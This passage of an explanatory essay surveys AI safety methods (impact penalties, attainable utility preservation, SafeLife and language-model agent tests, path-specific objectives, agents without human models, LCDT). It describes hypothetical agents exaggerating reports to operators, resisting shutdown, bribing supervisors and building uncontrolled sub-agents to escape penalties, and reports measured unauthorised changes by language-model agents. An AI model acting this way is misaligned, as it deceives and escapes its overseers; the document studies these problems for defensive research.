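Designers can't fix this just by choosing different facts. If the list includes how the operators behave, the agent has a reason to keep their behaviour as it would have been. If the list omits their behaviour, the agent can change it without penalty, and may still have a use for their laboratories. Adding the state of the operators' brains to the list would heavily penalise the agent for editing them, but would also penalise it for everything the operators learned from an honest report. Yudkowsky adds that an agent that plans across several tasks may try to influence its programmers to give it tasks with less impact.

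The designers want to exempt the good consequences of a cure, such as patients noticing that they are well. Yudkowsky returns to the task of painting cars pink to show why a general rule for this is hard to find. If the penalty ignores everything that follows from completing the task, the agent is not penalised when people notice that their cars are pink. But if it used self-replicating machines as paint, it is also not penalised when the machines go on to eat bystanders, since this follows from the painting too. People would accept the first consequence but not the second. A rule that separated them would have to define which consequences are good, and a low-impact agent was meant to make that definition unnecessary.

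Yudkowsky considers a more neutral rule, under which the agent may cause whatever most ways of doing the task would cause. Nearly every way of painting a car lets people see the new colour, and few ways release replicating machines. But when the task is to shut down a nuclear power station, people want the agent to avoid releasing radiation, even if a typical shutdown would release some. His fallback is to have the agent list all the large effects of a plan for its operators, in order of size, so that they could approve the few they wanted. This would suit a cure with a short list of important effects, but the designers would have to ensure that the agent had no preference about which effects the operators approved.

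Changing what the agent compares the world with removes some of these incentives, and Naiff and Goel review three options. An agent that compares the world with its state when the agent started has a reason to resist every later change, including changes that other people make. An agent that compares it with a world in which the agent never acted has a reason to offset its own effects. An agent that compares each new action with doing nothing from now on has no reason to undo its earlier actions, because their effects are present in both cases. This third option works badly for a self-driving car approaching a bend, because a car that does nothing will crash. The incentive to offset also returns if the agent chooses a whole plan at once, because the plan can include a later step that cancels an earlier one.

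### Penalising changes in what the agent can do

Attainable utility preservation compares each action with the null action at that moment. It doesn't need a list of facts about the world, because it penalises changes in how well the agent could achieve other goals. In 2020 Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, gave the reward for taking action *a* in state *s* as

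*r*AUP(*s*, *a*) = *r*(*s*, *a*) − (*λ*/*n*) × Σ |*Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) − *Q*ᵢ(*s*, ∅)|.

Here *r* is the ordinary reward for the task, ∅ is the null action, and *λ* sets the size of the penalty, as *μ* did before. The designers choose *n* other goals, and the sum runs over all of them. *Q*ᵢ(*s*, *a*) is the total reward the agent could expect from goal *i* if it took action *a* in state *s* and then pursued goal *i* as well as possible, with later rewards counting for less.

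Suppose there is one other goal, *λ* is 1, and a factory robot could earn 10 points on that goal after doing nothing. If it walks across the floor, it could still earn 9.9, so the penalty is 0.1. If it smashes the conveyor belt, it could earn only 2, and the penalty is 8. If it seizes a second factory, it could earn 30, and the penalty is 20, because the formula counts gains in ability as well as losses.

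Penalising the agent for gains in its own abilities helps to protect the operators. If it persuaded them never to switch it off, it would be better able to achieve almost any goal, so it would receive a large penalty. But it would also be penalised if its honest results led them to give it more laboratories. And it could manipulate people without penalty if this left its own abilities unchanged, for instance by frightening a reluctant patient into joining a trial.

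Naiff and Goel describe another way to avoid the penalty, one that Armstrong had already studied. Because the formula measures only what the agent itself could do, the agent can build a second agent that it doesn't control and gain power without being penalised. They point out that it could also persuade a human to act for it.

### SafeLife

The best-known tests of these penalties use the game SafeLife. Wainwright and Eckersley (2019), in *SafeLife 1.0*, based it on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die according to how many of their neighbours are alive, so a small disturbance can spread a long way. The agent earns points by creating patterns in blue squares or removing red ones. Green patterns on the board don't affect its points. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end of a game differ from how they would have looked if the agent had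 done nothing. An agent that left them alone would have a side-effect score of 0.

Wainwright and Eckersley first tried a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. On a still board, agents without a penalty achieved 76% of the possible performance at removing red patterns and had a side-effect score of 0.27. A penalty of 1 per cell lowered these figures to 70% and 0.19, and a penalty of 2 lowered them to 53% and 0.10.

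On boards with "spawners", which keep producing new yellow cells at random, setting the same penalty to 0.5 raised the disruption of the yellow patterns from 0.09 to 0.91, because the agents destroyed the new cells to bring the board back towards its starting state. The penalty created a stasis incentive in a real program because it also applied to changes that the spawners had caused.

Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility preservation on four SafeLife tasks, using one extra goal that they generated automatically. An agent wandered at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress what the agent saw into a single number. The extra goal was to make that number high. They then compared agents with and without the penalty.

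| Task | Reward, compared with no penalty | Side effects, compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, few green cells | Higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, many green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Remove patterns | About the same | About 75% |
| Create patterns while spawners add cells | 111% | 39% |

The simple penalty on changed cells sometimes produced fewer side effects than attainable utility preservation, but agents trained with it earned less reward, and usually none when spawners were present. Attainable utility preservation could raise the reward because the agents hadn't learned to play perfectly. Turner and colleagues suspect that its penalty helped them learn faster.

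They also varied the size of the penalty on the task with few green cells, which turned a safe and useful agent into a safe but useless one.

| Final value of *λ* | Reward | Side-effect score |
|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 0.00 |

The smallest penalty nearly halved the side effects and reduced the reward by only 2%. With larger penalties, the reward fell faster than the side effects, until the agent stopped moving. The good setting was easy to find in SafeLife because researchers could try several values and count the damaged cells afterwards. They couldn't safely do this with an agent whose mistakes might be permanent. SafeLife also contains no people, so we can't learn from it whether such a penalty would discourage manipulation or encourage it.

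### Listing the permitted changes

Whitelisting is a more direct approach, in which the designers list the changes the agent may cause and penalise all others. Turner tried this in 100 small grid worlds with breakable objects. When the agent's sensors were reasonably accurate, the whitelisting agent completed every world without a side effect, while an ordinary learning agent broke more than 80 vases.

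A whitelist penalises the agent even for harms that nobody thought of, because those harms aren't on the list. Yudkowsky makes the related point that a list of forbidden changes stops working when the agent gains the ability to affect something new. A whitelist can also allow a change in only one direction, such as from sick to healthy.

But Turner's agent is also penalised for changes that other people cause, a problem he calls clinginess. If it cures patients, more people will be alive to break things later, so it might cure them and then put them in stasis. Comparing the world with one in which the agent did nothing would help only partly, because people's reactions to what the agent does would still count against it. The list of permitted changes is especially hard to write where it covers the operators. It must allow them to come to believe that a drug works, but unless it also specifies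 how, it permits the agent to convince them with a false report.

Whitelists are easier to write for office software, where every change is a separate record. *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) tested 11 language models on 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets. For each task, the researchers listed the changes the user had authorised, and a program compared the list with what the model did. The models made unauthorised changes in 15.2% of all runs, and in 12.8% of the runs that met the user's goal. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, such as forwarding a message when two had the same subject. In those cases, the model was supposed to ask before changing anything. When the request was clear, 4.1% of successful runs included an unauthorised change.

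The trade-off between usefulness and avoiding unauthorised changes varied by model. GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V3.2 each met the goal in about 88% of runs, but GPT-5.4 made unauthorised changes in 7.5% of them and DeepSeek V3.2 in 23.9%. The test counts broken permissions but doesn't measure the harm they did. It also depends on someone knowing in advance what each task requires, which is usually possible for a secretary's tasks but not for a search for an unknown cure.

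Software outside the model can also enforce a list. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) mentions Progent, which gives each tool call only the permissions it needs, and POLAR, which blocks actions that are hard to reverse.

### Penalties on language-model agents

Researchers have recently begun to apply side-effect penalties to agents built on language models. *The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) reports an experiment in which agents could do one team a favour at the expense of an absent team. In the cases designed as traps, 43.9% of the favours did harm. A penalty for harming the absent team cut this to 24.1%, but it also reduced the share of favours granted from 77.5% to 70.5%. Automatic feedback about errors caused by earlier favours seemed instead to help agents keep granting favours while choosing safer ways to do so.

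*RLVP* (2026) describes a training method that penalises particular kinds of bad step, such as changing something without reading it first, and rewards the agent for finishing the task. On simple tasks, the agents almost stopped breaking the rules and still succeeded at a high rate. On harder tasks, harmful actions fell about sixfold. But the small model used there succeeded only about 10% of the time with the penalty and 12% without it, so the experiment provides little evidence of how much the penalty would lower a capable agent's success rate.

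The closest descendant of Turner's method comes from Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*. Calculating *Q*ᵢ is impractical for a language-model agent, so they replace the other goals with overseers, such as smaller models that give each proposed action a score. The penalty Δ adds up how far these scores differ from the scores for a cautious action, which may be doing nothing. The system picks the action with the highest *U* − *λ*Δ, where *U* is the agent's own score for the action. It then adjusts *λ* according to what happened:

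new *λ* = old *λ* + *η*(*ℓ* − *α*).

Here *ℓ* is the harm observed after the action, on a scale from 0 to 1, *α* is the average harm the operators will tolerate, and *η* sets the size of the adjustment. With *η* = 1 and *α* = 0.05, a harmless action lowers *λ* by 0.05, and an action with the maximum harm raises it by 0.95. The operators therefore don't have to guess the right penalty in advance, which was the difficulty with Armstrong and Levinstein's dial.

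Overman and Bayati prove that the average harm eventually falls to *α* or below. In a modified version of SWE-bench, a set of software-repair tasks, weak overseers restrained a stronger agent with harmful aims. In MACHIAVELLI, a collection of text-based games, the method greatly reduced ethical violations while the agent kept earning reward.

The proof works because a large enough *λ* makes the system choose the cautious action every time, so it guarantees safety but not usefulness. It also covers only observed harm. A hidden flaw in a program may show up in a later test, but operators who have been deceived will record no harm. Each successful deception would then lower *λ* and leave the agent freer to deceive them again.

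## Can an agent be trained to have no reason to influence certain things?

A penalty leaves the agent with everything it could gain by manipulating its operators. Designers could instead try to remove the gain, so that the agent scores the same whatever its operators come to believe. This is the most exact version of the proposal, because researchers can state it mathematically and prove things about it.

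### Drawing an agent's reasons

A causal influence diagram is a set of boxes joined by arrows, where each arrow points from a cause to something it directly affects. One box is the agent's decision, another is its utility (the score it tries to maximise), and the rest are facts about the world. An arrow into the decision shows what the agent knows when it decides. The arrows can't form a loop, and none can start at the utility box.

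Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, draw one for a system that recommends posts to the users of a website. The system decides which posts to show, and its score is the number of clicks. The posts affect the clicks along two routes:

- posts → clicks
- posts → opinions → clicks

The system can earn clicks by showing users posts that already interest them, and its designers are happy for it to do so. But posts also change users' opinions, which affect what they click on next. The designers don't want the system to stir people up with polarising posts in order to make their clicks more predictable.

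A comment under *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) gives a numerical example. Suppose the system lines up five posts, and at each link the user either clicks through to the next post or leaves the site. Users click on a link to a cat post half the time. They click on a first panda post only 40% of the time, but anyone who clicks becomes so fond of pandas that they click on every later panda post. Five cat posts get an average of 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625 + 0.03125, or about 0.97 clicks. Five panda posts get an average of 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks. A system that maximises clicks therefore shows pandas because of their effect on the user's opinions.

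An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable if its action can change its score by changing that variable. Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain this in *Incentives from a causal perspective* by imagining that the agent has two copies of its decision. One affects the world only through the variable, and the other affects it in every other way. If changing the first copy changes the score, the agent has the incentive.

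In symbols, let *U*(*a*, *x*) be the score when the agent takes action *a* and the variable has the value *x*, and let *X*(*a*) be the value that *a* gives the variable. There is an instrumental control incentive on *X* if, for every best action *a*\*, some other action *d* makes

E[*U*(*a*\*, *X*(*d*))] ≠ E[*U*(*a*\*, *X*(*a*\*))].

On the left, the agent acts as before, but the variable takes the value *d* would have given it. In the example, the system still shows five panda posts, but the user has the opinions of someone who has seen only cats. The user clicks on each panda post 40% of the time, for an average of 0.66 clicks. Since 0.66 is not 2, the system has an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions.

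The diagram offers a quicker test. An agent can have this incentive only if arrows lead from its decision to the variable and on to its score. Without such a route, either the agent's action can't change the variable or the variable can't change the score, and in both cases the two sides of the formula are equal. A route doesn't prove that the incentive exists. Everitt and colleagues show only that some set of numbers fitting the diagram would produce one, and the diagram doesn't show how strong it would be.

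An agent has reason to influence something only if it can do so and would benefit. A chess program would gain if its opponent resigned on the first move, but it has no way to make this happen. *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* (Carey, Langlois and colleagues, 2020) uses this case to explain why an earlier definition, which covered anything an agent would like to control, was too broad.

### Removing the second route

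Everitt and colleagues suggest removing the incentive by rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks instead of real ones. A separate model, trained on the user's original preferences, makes the predictions. Posts still change the user's opinions, but this no longer affects the score. The expected score is now 0.66 clicks for the panda posts and 0.97 for the cat posts, so the system shows cats. The limit makes the recommender less useful, because the site loses about half its clicks.

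The model must predict what the original user would have clicked on, without the effects of any posts the user has read since. Developers might do this by training it on users who each saw a single post. The same commenter points out that this throws away most of the available data and may produce much worse recommendations. Websites learn about people by pooling clicks from many users, most of whom have already read many posts.

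*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this repair into a general method. It divides the world into a robust state, which the agent may use freely, and a delicate state, which the agent should not use as a means to an end. A delicate state is subtle, meaning that designers find it hard to write a reward for it, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action can easily harm it.

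Designers may find a reward hard to write for several reasons. Nobody can rank political beliefs from best to worst, and it might be wrong to try. Sometimes designers have a ranking in mind but don't trust themselves to describe it. An agent might also be able to alter the program that calculates its reward, and then no penalty for doing so would deter it. The law may forbid rewarding an agent for moving a share price. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as people may ask judges to apply the law without considering the political consequences.

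The operators' opinion of the disease agent is delicate by this definition, because no one can specify in advance what they should believe about an untested drug, and a capable agent could easily mislead them.

The method makes people safer only if a third condition holds, which is that the delicate state is stable, meaning that actions not aimed at it are unlikely to harm it. Farquhar and colleagues compare such a state to a puzzle box that comes apart under the right pressure in the right places but survives being used as a mallet. They also mention software that makes people type "Delete my_repo" before it erases a project, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to delete the project. Removing an agent's reason to do harm is most useful in such cases, where only a deliberate act is likely to cause harm.

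### Scoring an action as if people had not changed

The method scores each action by its effects on the agent's goal but leaves out any effect that passes through the delicate state. Let *Z*(*a*) be the value that action *a* gives the delicate state, and let *ā* be a default action chosen by the designers.

1. The ordinary score for *a* is *U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*)). Switching from *ā* to *a* can change this score directly or by changing *Z*.
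2. To leave out the change through *Z*, hold it at *Z*(*ā*), the value it would have had under the default action. The remaining effect of *a* is *U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*)) − *U*(*ā*, *Z*(*ā*)).
3. The second term is the same for every *a*. The agent therefore does best by choosing the action with the highest E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))].

Farquhar and colleagues call this a path-specific objective. In a task with many steps, they also hold the delicate state at its default values for every later step. This removes the arrows into the delicate state from both the agent's actions and the robust state. If the arrows from the robust state remained, an agent that may freely use money could spend it on changing somebody's mind.

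A path-specific objective changes only how the agent is scored, so the agent's actions still affect people. Unlike an impact penalty, it gives the agent no reason to keep its operators behaving as they would have without the agent, because the score doesn't depend on their actual state.

For the same reason, the objective doesn't penalize manipulation. In the table of plans for the disease agent, an honest report led to 60,000 cures and exaggeration led to 80,000, because the exaggeration won more laboratories. If the default is an honest report, and the operators' beliefs are held at what that report would have produced, exaggeration wins no extra laboratories and the two plans tie at 60,000. Armstrong and Gorman make the general point that such methods often still allow a bad plan and remove only part of the incentive to choose it.

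Designers also need a value for *Z*(*ā*), which describes something that didn't happen. Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate it.

| Method | Assumption about the delicate state | When it is suitable |
|---|---|---|
| Policy baseline | It develops as it would if the agent followed a trusted default policy | Designers can simulate the whole system |
| State baseline | It follows a rule that the designers write | They know how it usually changes |
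| Fixed state | It stays as it is now | They can record it and expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as rules of thumb. In all three, the estimate must not depend on the agent's actual choice, even indirectly, or the incentive comes back.

Experiments alone can't determine the correct value over more than one step, because the robust state would have to develop as if the agent had taken one action while the delicate state developed as if it had taken another. An accurate simulation can combine the two. A poor estimate may lead the agent to choose badly, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to change the delicate state, since nothing the agent does can alter the estimate.

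### The ice cream and the river

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent whose goal is to reach an ice cream before it melts. If the agent takes the long path, it arrives late. A short path beside a river is quicker, but a person is standing in the way. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long way | 1 point | 1 point |
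| Take the short way | Nothing happens | 10 points |
| Push the person | The person falls in; no points | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river, takes the short way and scores 10 points. Suppose the designers instead use the fixed-state method, which scores the agent as if the person stays on the path whatever the agent does. The short way then earns nothing, even after a push, because the person still counts as blocking it. The long way earns 1 point, so the agent takes it.

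If the person falls in without being pushed, the current state becomes "in the river". The objective now treats that state as fixed, so the short way is worth 10 points and the agent takes it. The agent responds to a change in the delicate state but has no reason to cause one.

The experiment also included a clumsy agent that acted at random one time in ten. It sometimes pushed the person by mistake and then took the short way, which raised its average score to 1.43. Farquhar and colleagues added a penalty of 11 for pushing, to judge the agents by what people would want. With the penalty, the ordinary agent scored −1, the careful agent with the path-specific objective 1, and the clumsy one 0.9.

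In a world this small, the designers could have trained the agent with that penalty, but the method is meant for cases where they can't write one. They may also be less happy with how the agent adapts to accidents when the delicate state is in someone's head. If the disease agent's operators misread a chart and became too generous with money, an agent trained this way would have no reason to correct them before spending it.

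### Users whose tastes drift anyway

The second experiment used a simulated recommender system built earlier by David Krueger and colleagues, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Neural networks act as the recommenders. They choose articles for a sample of users and earn a point for each click. Users who click become more loyal, so they visit more often. The simulation also assumes that users become more interested in the topics they see. Every ten steps, copies of the best recommenders replace the worst ones, which over time favours recommenders whose users have become easy to predict.

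Farquhar and colleagues treated users' preferences as delicate and their loyalty as robust, because they thought a service may fairly earn loyalty by being good. They then changed the score that decided which recommenders survived, calculating it as if users' preferences had followed one of three baselines. The fixed state used the preferences at the start. The policy baseline used a simulation of the preferences that random recommendations would have produced. The state baseline assumed that each user came to like their favourite topic slightly more at every step.

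Over 100 runs with different random seeds, all three methods reduced the drift in preferences by similar amounts, though the policy baseline reduced it slightly more. The recommenders remained about as accurate as before, and loyalty changed at about the same rate. Training took less than 15% longer. In this simulation, the limit made the recommenders only slightly less useful.

Krueger and colleagues had tried another remedy. They moved each recommender to a different group of users at every step, so that it would not benefit from the users it had changed. This seemed to work at first because it slowed the recommenders' learning, but later it made them more accurate, and users' preferences drifted further.

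None of the methods stopped the drift. Even a recommender that chose articles at random, and so had no incentive to change people's preferences, shifted them somewhat. This is because the simulation's rules make people keener on whatever they see. An accurate recommender shows football articles to football fans because they click on them, which makes them even keener on football. Preferences here are delicate but not stable, so removing the incentive to change them doesn't keep them safe.

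No number of harmless actions can prove that something is stable, though one harmful accident can prove that it isn't. Farquhar and colleagues think it is reasonable to assume stability for a program that calculates rewards, which engineers can isolate, and for political preferences, which already withstand pressure from many sides. They add that the assumption could fail if the articles that best suit a person's present opinions happen to radicalise that person. The operators of a drug-discovery agent may be no more stable. After fifty honest and correct reports, they might stop checking, even though the agent never aimed at this.

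In a 2025 revision of their paper, Carey and colleagues introduced the impact incentive to cover such cases. An agent has an impact incentive on anything its best policy will predictably change, whether as a means or as a side effect. Designers who want to protect an unstable part of the world have to look for impact incentives as well.

### When another variable gives the same result

More troubling, Armstrong and Gorman found that an agent may keep behaving as if it had the incentive. Their example is a mobile game that matches each new player with a stronger opponent who carries an expensive weapon. The new player loses, blames the loss on the weapon and buys one. To prevent this, the designers score the matching system on what the player would have bought if their opinion of the weapons had not changed.

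Suppose the player can buy either a longsword or an equally good but more expensive sword with flashy effects. Either opponent teaches the player that swords are useful, but only the flashy opponent changes the player's opinion of which sword is better. The method works here because, with the original opinion restored, the system predicts that the player will buy the cheaper longsword in both cases, so it gains nothing from the flashy opponent.

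Now replace the flashy sword with a mace. An opponent with a mace raises the player's opinion of maces and also teaches the player how to use one. The system's data therefore contain two kinds of player:

- players with sword skills and their original opinion, who buy the sword
- players with mace skills and a raised opinion of maces, who buy the mace

To calculate its score, the system has to predict what a player with mace skills and the original opinion would buy, but it has never seen such a player. The data fit the theory that opinions decide what people buy and the theory that skills do equally well. If the system has learned that skills decide, restoring the original opinion doesn't change its predictions, and it keeps promoting the mace.

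More data might include a few players with this combination, but they would be unusual. Armstrong and Gorman imagine an artist who buys the mace for its looks without noticing how powerful the weapons are. The system would then base its treatment of everyone on this artist.

The *Agent Incentives* team agreed that an agent with no control incentive on a variable may still influence it as a side effect, and said they had added the word "instrumental" to stress the distinction. Armstrong thought the danger went beyond side effects, because the system can learn to act just as it would if it were deliberately manipulating the player. The mathematics doesn't rule this out, because it concerns an agent that knows the true effect of each variable, while a trained system has to infer those effects from data.

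A commenter proposed treating the player's skills like their opinions. That would remove this stand-in, but others may exist, and each further cut removes another way for the system to earn its score. After enough cuts, the system would be safe but useless again, and the commenter acknowledged that designers could then more easily choose opponents with a random number generator.

### Older proposals that make the same cut

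Jessica Taylor, who proposed the quantilizer in 2015, worked out a similar idea that she credits to Chris Olah. *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel* (Taylor, 2016) describes an agent that maximises a result while ignoring its own influence through one channel, such as a shutdown button. Taylor uses the agent's own usual behaviour in place of a default action picked by the designers. The channel responds to an action *a* drawn from that behaviour, and the agent looks for the action *a*′ that does best given that response. A way of behaving counts as optimal only if no other would do better while the channel still responds to the original one.

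One reader illustrated this with a guessing game. The agent picks 0 or 1, and an opponent who sees the choice picks the same number. The agent wins a point if the numbers differ, so it never wins. If it always picked 0, the channel would show the opponent picking 0, and the agent's objective would favor switching to 1. The agent settles only when it picks each number half the time. Its expected score under this objective is then half a point per game, but its actual score is still zero.

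The gap between prediction and result can make an agent much less useful. In a longer game, the agent has ten steps, and at each one it can make a paperclip, shut down for good, press its own shutdown button or destroy the button. A person will press the button when there are eight paperclips. The agent earns a point per paperclip if nobody presses the button, and a point for each step it spends shut down if somebody does. An ordinary agent can earn 9 points by destroying the button first, but Taylor's agent gains nothing by destroying it. According to a reader's calculation, Taylor's agent shuts down immediately with probability 4/9, and otherwise makes paperclips until the person stops it. Its predicted score is about 5.6 points, but it earns 1.1 on average. It could have earned 7 by stopping after seven paperclips, but stopping there helps only because it keeps the person from pressing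 the button, and the agent ignores its effect on the button.

The agent may also ignore warnings. In another reader's example, a coin toss determines whether the button will be pressed, and the agent sees the coin first. People want paperclips if the button is pressed and staples if it isn't. The agent's objective leaves out what the coin reveals about the button, so if paperclips are worth more than staples, the agent makes paperclips every time. Such an agent might carry on when its operators show signs of wanting to stop it. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this mistake because it starts from the current situation, which includes the coin.

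*A brief note on factoring out certain variables* responds to the proposal by making the channel artificially independent of the agent's action. This version needs an assumed probability for each action, so designers still have to choose some kind of baseline.

Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, classify Taylor's method as a kind of path-specific objective and ask whether it makes an agent corrigible, meaning that the agent doesn't resist or manipulate operators who try to correct it or shut it down. They credit it with two advantages over utility indifference, an older method that gives the agent a compensating reward when the operators shut it down. The agent has a reason to prepare for instructions it may receive, and to avoid building other agents that would resist shutdown. But the agent has no incentive to inform its operators properly, because it has nothing to gain from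 their decisions and so has no more reason to warn them of a danger than to hide it.

Other researchers had applied the same cut to an agent's reward. An agent that learns from a supervisor's marks could score well by bribing the supervisor. In 2020, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues proposed decoupled approval, in which the supervisor marks a different action from the one the agent took. A bribe might still raise the mark, but the mark would apply to the other action, so training wouldn't specifically teach the agent to bribe. Farquhar and colleagues classify this as a policy baseline in which the default is a second sample from the agent's own policy.

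Counterfactual rewards protect the process that determines the agent's goal. An agent that learns its goal by asking people what they want could steer them towards wanting something easy. To prevent this, the designers reward it according to the goal people would have given if it had followed a default policy, so it gains nothing by asking leading questions. Here the delicate state is the reward function itself, and the designers have to estimate what people would have said in a conversation that didn't take place.

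### What designers would have to know

A path-specific objective needs a correct diagram of what affects what. The designers of a game know this because they wrote the rules, but in a hospital they would have to decide where "the operators' judgement" begins and "the information they asked for" ends. Farquhar and colleagues list the need for a correct diagram first among the practical difficulties, and the mace example shows how one overlooked connection can defeat the method.

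The simple test for an incentive also covers only one agent making one decision. Everitt and colleagues give an example from a common training method in which one network, the actor, chooses actions and another, the critic, scores them. The test finds no incentive for the actor to control the world, because the actor is judged by the critic's score and not by what happens afterwards. But the critic learns to predict the rewards that follow, so the actor ends up behaving as if it were trying to control the world. The results also assume that the agent maximises the objective its designers chose. A trained agent may have learned a different objective, like the agent that learned to get a button pressed when its teachers wanted strawberries.

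Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that deciding what is delicate is partly a moral choice. In their recommender example, they protected users' tastes but left users' loyalty open to influence. Someone worried about addictive websites might well have protected both. Protecting all of the operators' beliefs from the disease agent's influence would also remove much of the agent's reason to tell them about a cure.

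The designers must then measure whatever they have chosen to protect. They can measure loyalty by counting visits, but beliefs and trust are much harder to measure. With a policy baseline, they also need to predict what their operators would have believed if the agent had acted differently. This requires a good model of how those particular people think, which an agent would also need to manipulate them.

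## Does it help if the agent does not model people?

An agent that has no idea how its operators think can't plan to deceive them, because it can't predict which false report they would believe. Several researchers have therefore proposed agents that know a lot about molecules but very little about how people think. Such an agent might still mislead its operators by accident or find a trick by trial and error.

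### Why leave people out

Ramana Kumar, then a research scientist at DeepMind, and Scott Garrabrant, then a research fellow at MIRI, argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers were neglecting this option. By "human models" they mean models of what people want, approve of or do, including any that an AI learns from people's ratings of its work.

Kumar and Garrabrant mainly worry that an AI's models of people make inspections of its work less informative. They imagine an AI that designs a transport system for a new city. Its designers test it on invented cities, and the plans look sensible. If the AI knows nothing about people, this is good evidence that the plans are sensible, because the AI had no way of aiming at what looks good. If it has learned what people approve of, it may have found a bad plan that looks good, which could be easier than finding a good one.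 They compare it to a student who studies past exam papers instead of the subject.

Suppose half of an AI's plans are good, and inspectors approve 90% of the good plans and 10% of the bad ones. An approved plan then has a 90% chance of being good. If the AI learns to make its bad plans so convincing that inspectors approve 90% of those too, the chance falls to 50%, the same as with no inspection.

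Keeping the AI ignorant of people doesn't remove the problem entirely. Designers who keep rejecting and repairing flawed versions of an AI tend to end up with a version whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker, because it acts only when people step in, not every time the AI searches for a plan.

Kumar and Garrabrant also worry about programming mistakes. If a programmer accidentally reverses the sign of an AI's objective, the result is likely to be worse when the objective concerns human preferences than when it concerns solving puzzles. An AI with an accurate model of people may also need only a small design change to start manipulating them. They add that a sufficiently detailed model of a person might itself be able to suffer.

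They concede that such an AI may be hard to use. For example, it is difficult to specify a transport system without describing what passengers want. Explicit instructions usually leave out something people care about, and an AI without human models can't guess what is missing. Some jobs may also be easiest to do by imitating human thought. And the AI may still learn about people indirectly, since even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever set it. Close supervision would add to this, because the agent could learn about its operators from what they approve and reject.

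### Permitted models of minds

A less drastic option is to allow the agent a crude model of people. In Arbital's *Behaviorist genie*, Yudkowsky describes an AI that carries out limited orders and models minds only in ways its designers have approved. The name refers to the behaviourist psychologists, who avoided discussing what goes on inside people's heads. Such an AI could understand material objects and technology extremely well. It might know that a nurse arrives at nine and takes blood samples, but have no theory of what would make her break the rules.

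Yudkowsky sketches two ways to build such an agent. In one, the AI may improve itself, but it detects when a problem is becoming one about minds and uses an approved model to handle it. In the other, the AI runs on a known algorithm and doesn't improve itself, and its designers shape its abilities to make it poor at modelling people.

The detection would have to be very reliable. People affect much of what an agent observes, so the detector would need to recognise a model of a person even when the agent was ostensibly modelling something else, such as hospital admissions or the price of a chemical. Human monitors could approve each new subject before the agent thinks about it, but Yudkowsky points out that this becomes very laborious if the agent requests a new subject every second. He suggests that designers might let the agent model some of its programmers' intentions, but not well enough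 to manipulate the programmers.

In a comment published on Arbital, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the idea deserved much attention. He said he would be shocked if people accepted such a large loss of ability for the sake of safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that was safe until it started thinking about people. He would take that as a sign that something was deeply wrong with the AI and would probably cause trouble in another way. His objection is serious for a disease agent restrained only by its ignorance.

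### A sandbox for science

*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes a version called STEM AI. Developers would train it only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would also use transparency tools to examine what its neural network was computing and check that it wasn't modeling anything outside its sandbox.

Evan Hubinger thinks STEM AIs could be useful enough for many purposes. Solving purely scientific problems such as protein folding could bring huge economic gains and help to cure major illnesses. But he doesn't think the training makes the AI's goals safe. In the limit, he expects the best STEM AIs to have instrumental reasons to act against people, so safety depends on keeping them from ever considering the outside world.

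This is harder than it sounds, because an AI that models only its sandbox can still build another AI that models other things. A drug-design program might train a second program to predict which experiments succeed, and the second program might learn that they succeed more often when a particular technician is on duty. Hubinger suggests preventing the AI from creating anything that pursues goals of its own, or ensuring that whatever it creates has very short-term goals. He hopes that either task would be easier if the AI did not model people.

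He also thinks a STEM AI would be nearly useless for making other AIs safe, since that requires thinking about people and what they want. It could even make the world more dangerous if the technology it produced made advanced AI easier to build but no safer.

### An agent that thinks it can't affect anyone

Shimi and Hubinger (2021), in *LCDT, A Myopic Decision Theory*, leave people in the agent's model of the world and change how the agent uses it. LCDT stands for "lonely" causal decision theory. Ordinary causal decision theory tells an agent to choose the action with the best expected effects. A lonely agent does the same but assumes that its action has no effect on anybody's decisions. It chooses in four steps:

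1. It draws a causal model of the situation and labels every point where an agent makes a decision. These include the decisions of the people around it and its own later ones.
2. It finds every path from its present decision to another decision and cuts the last arrow on that path.
3. It predicts the other decisions from a fixed estimate of what it was likely to do, whatever it now chooses.
4. It takes the action with the highest expected score in the altered model.

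Let *U*(*a*, *h*) be the agent's score when it takes action *a* and a person takes action *h*. An ordinary agent predicts the person's behaviour with P(*h* | *a*), which depends on *a*. A lonely agent uses

P₀(*h*) = Σ *π*(*a*′) P(*h* | *a*′),

where *π*(*a*′) is the probability it gave to each of its own actions beforehand, and the sum runs over all of them. It then chooses the action with the highest Σ P₀(*h*) *U*(*a*, *h*), summed over everything the person might do.

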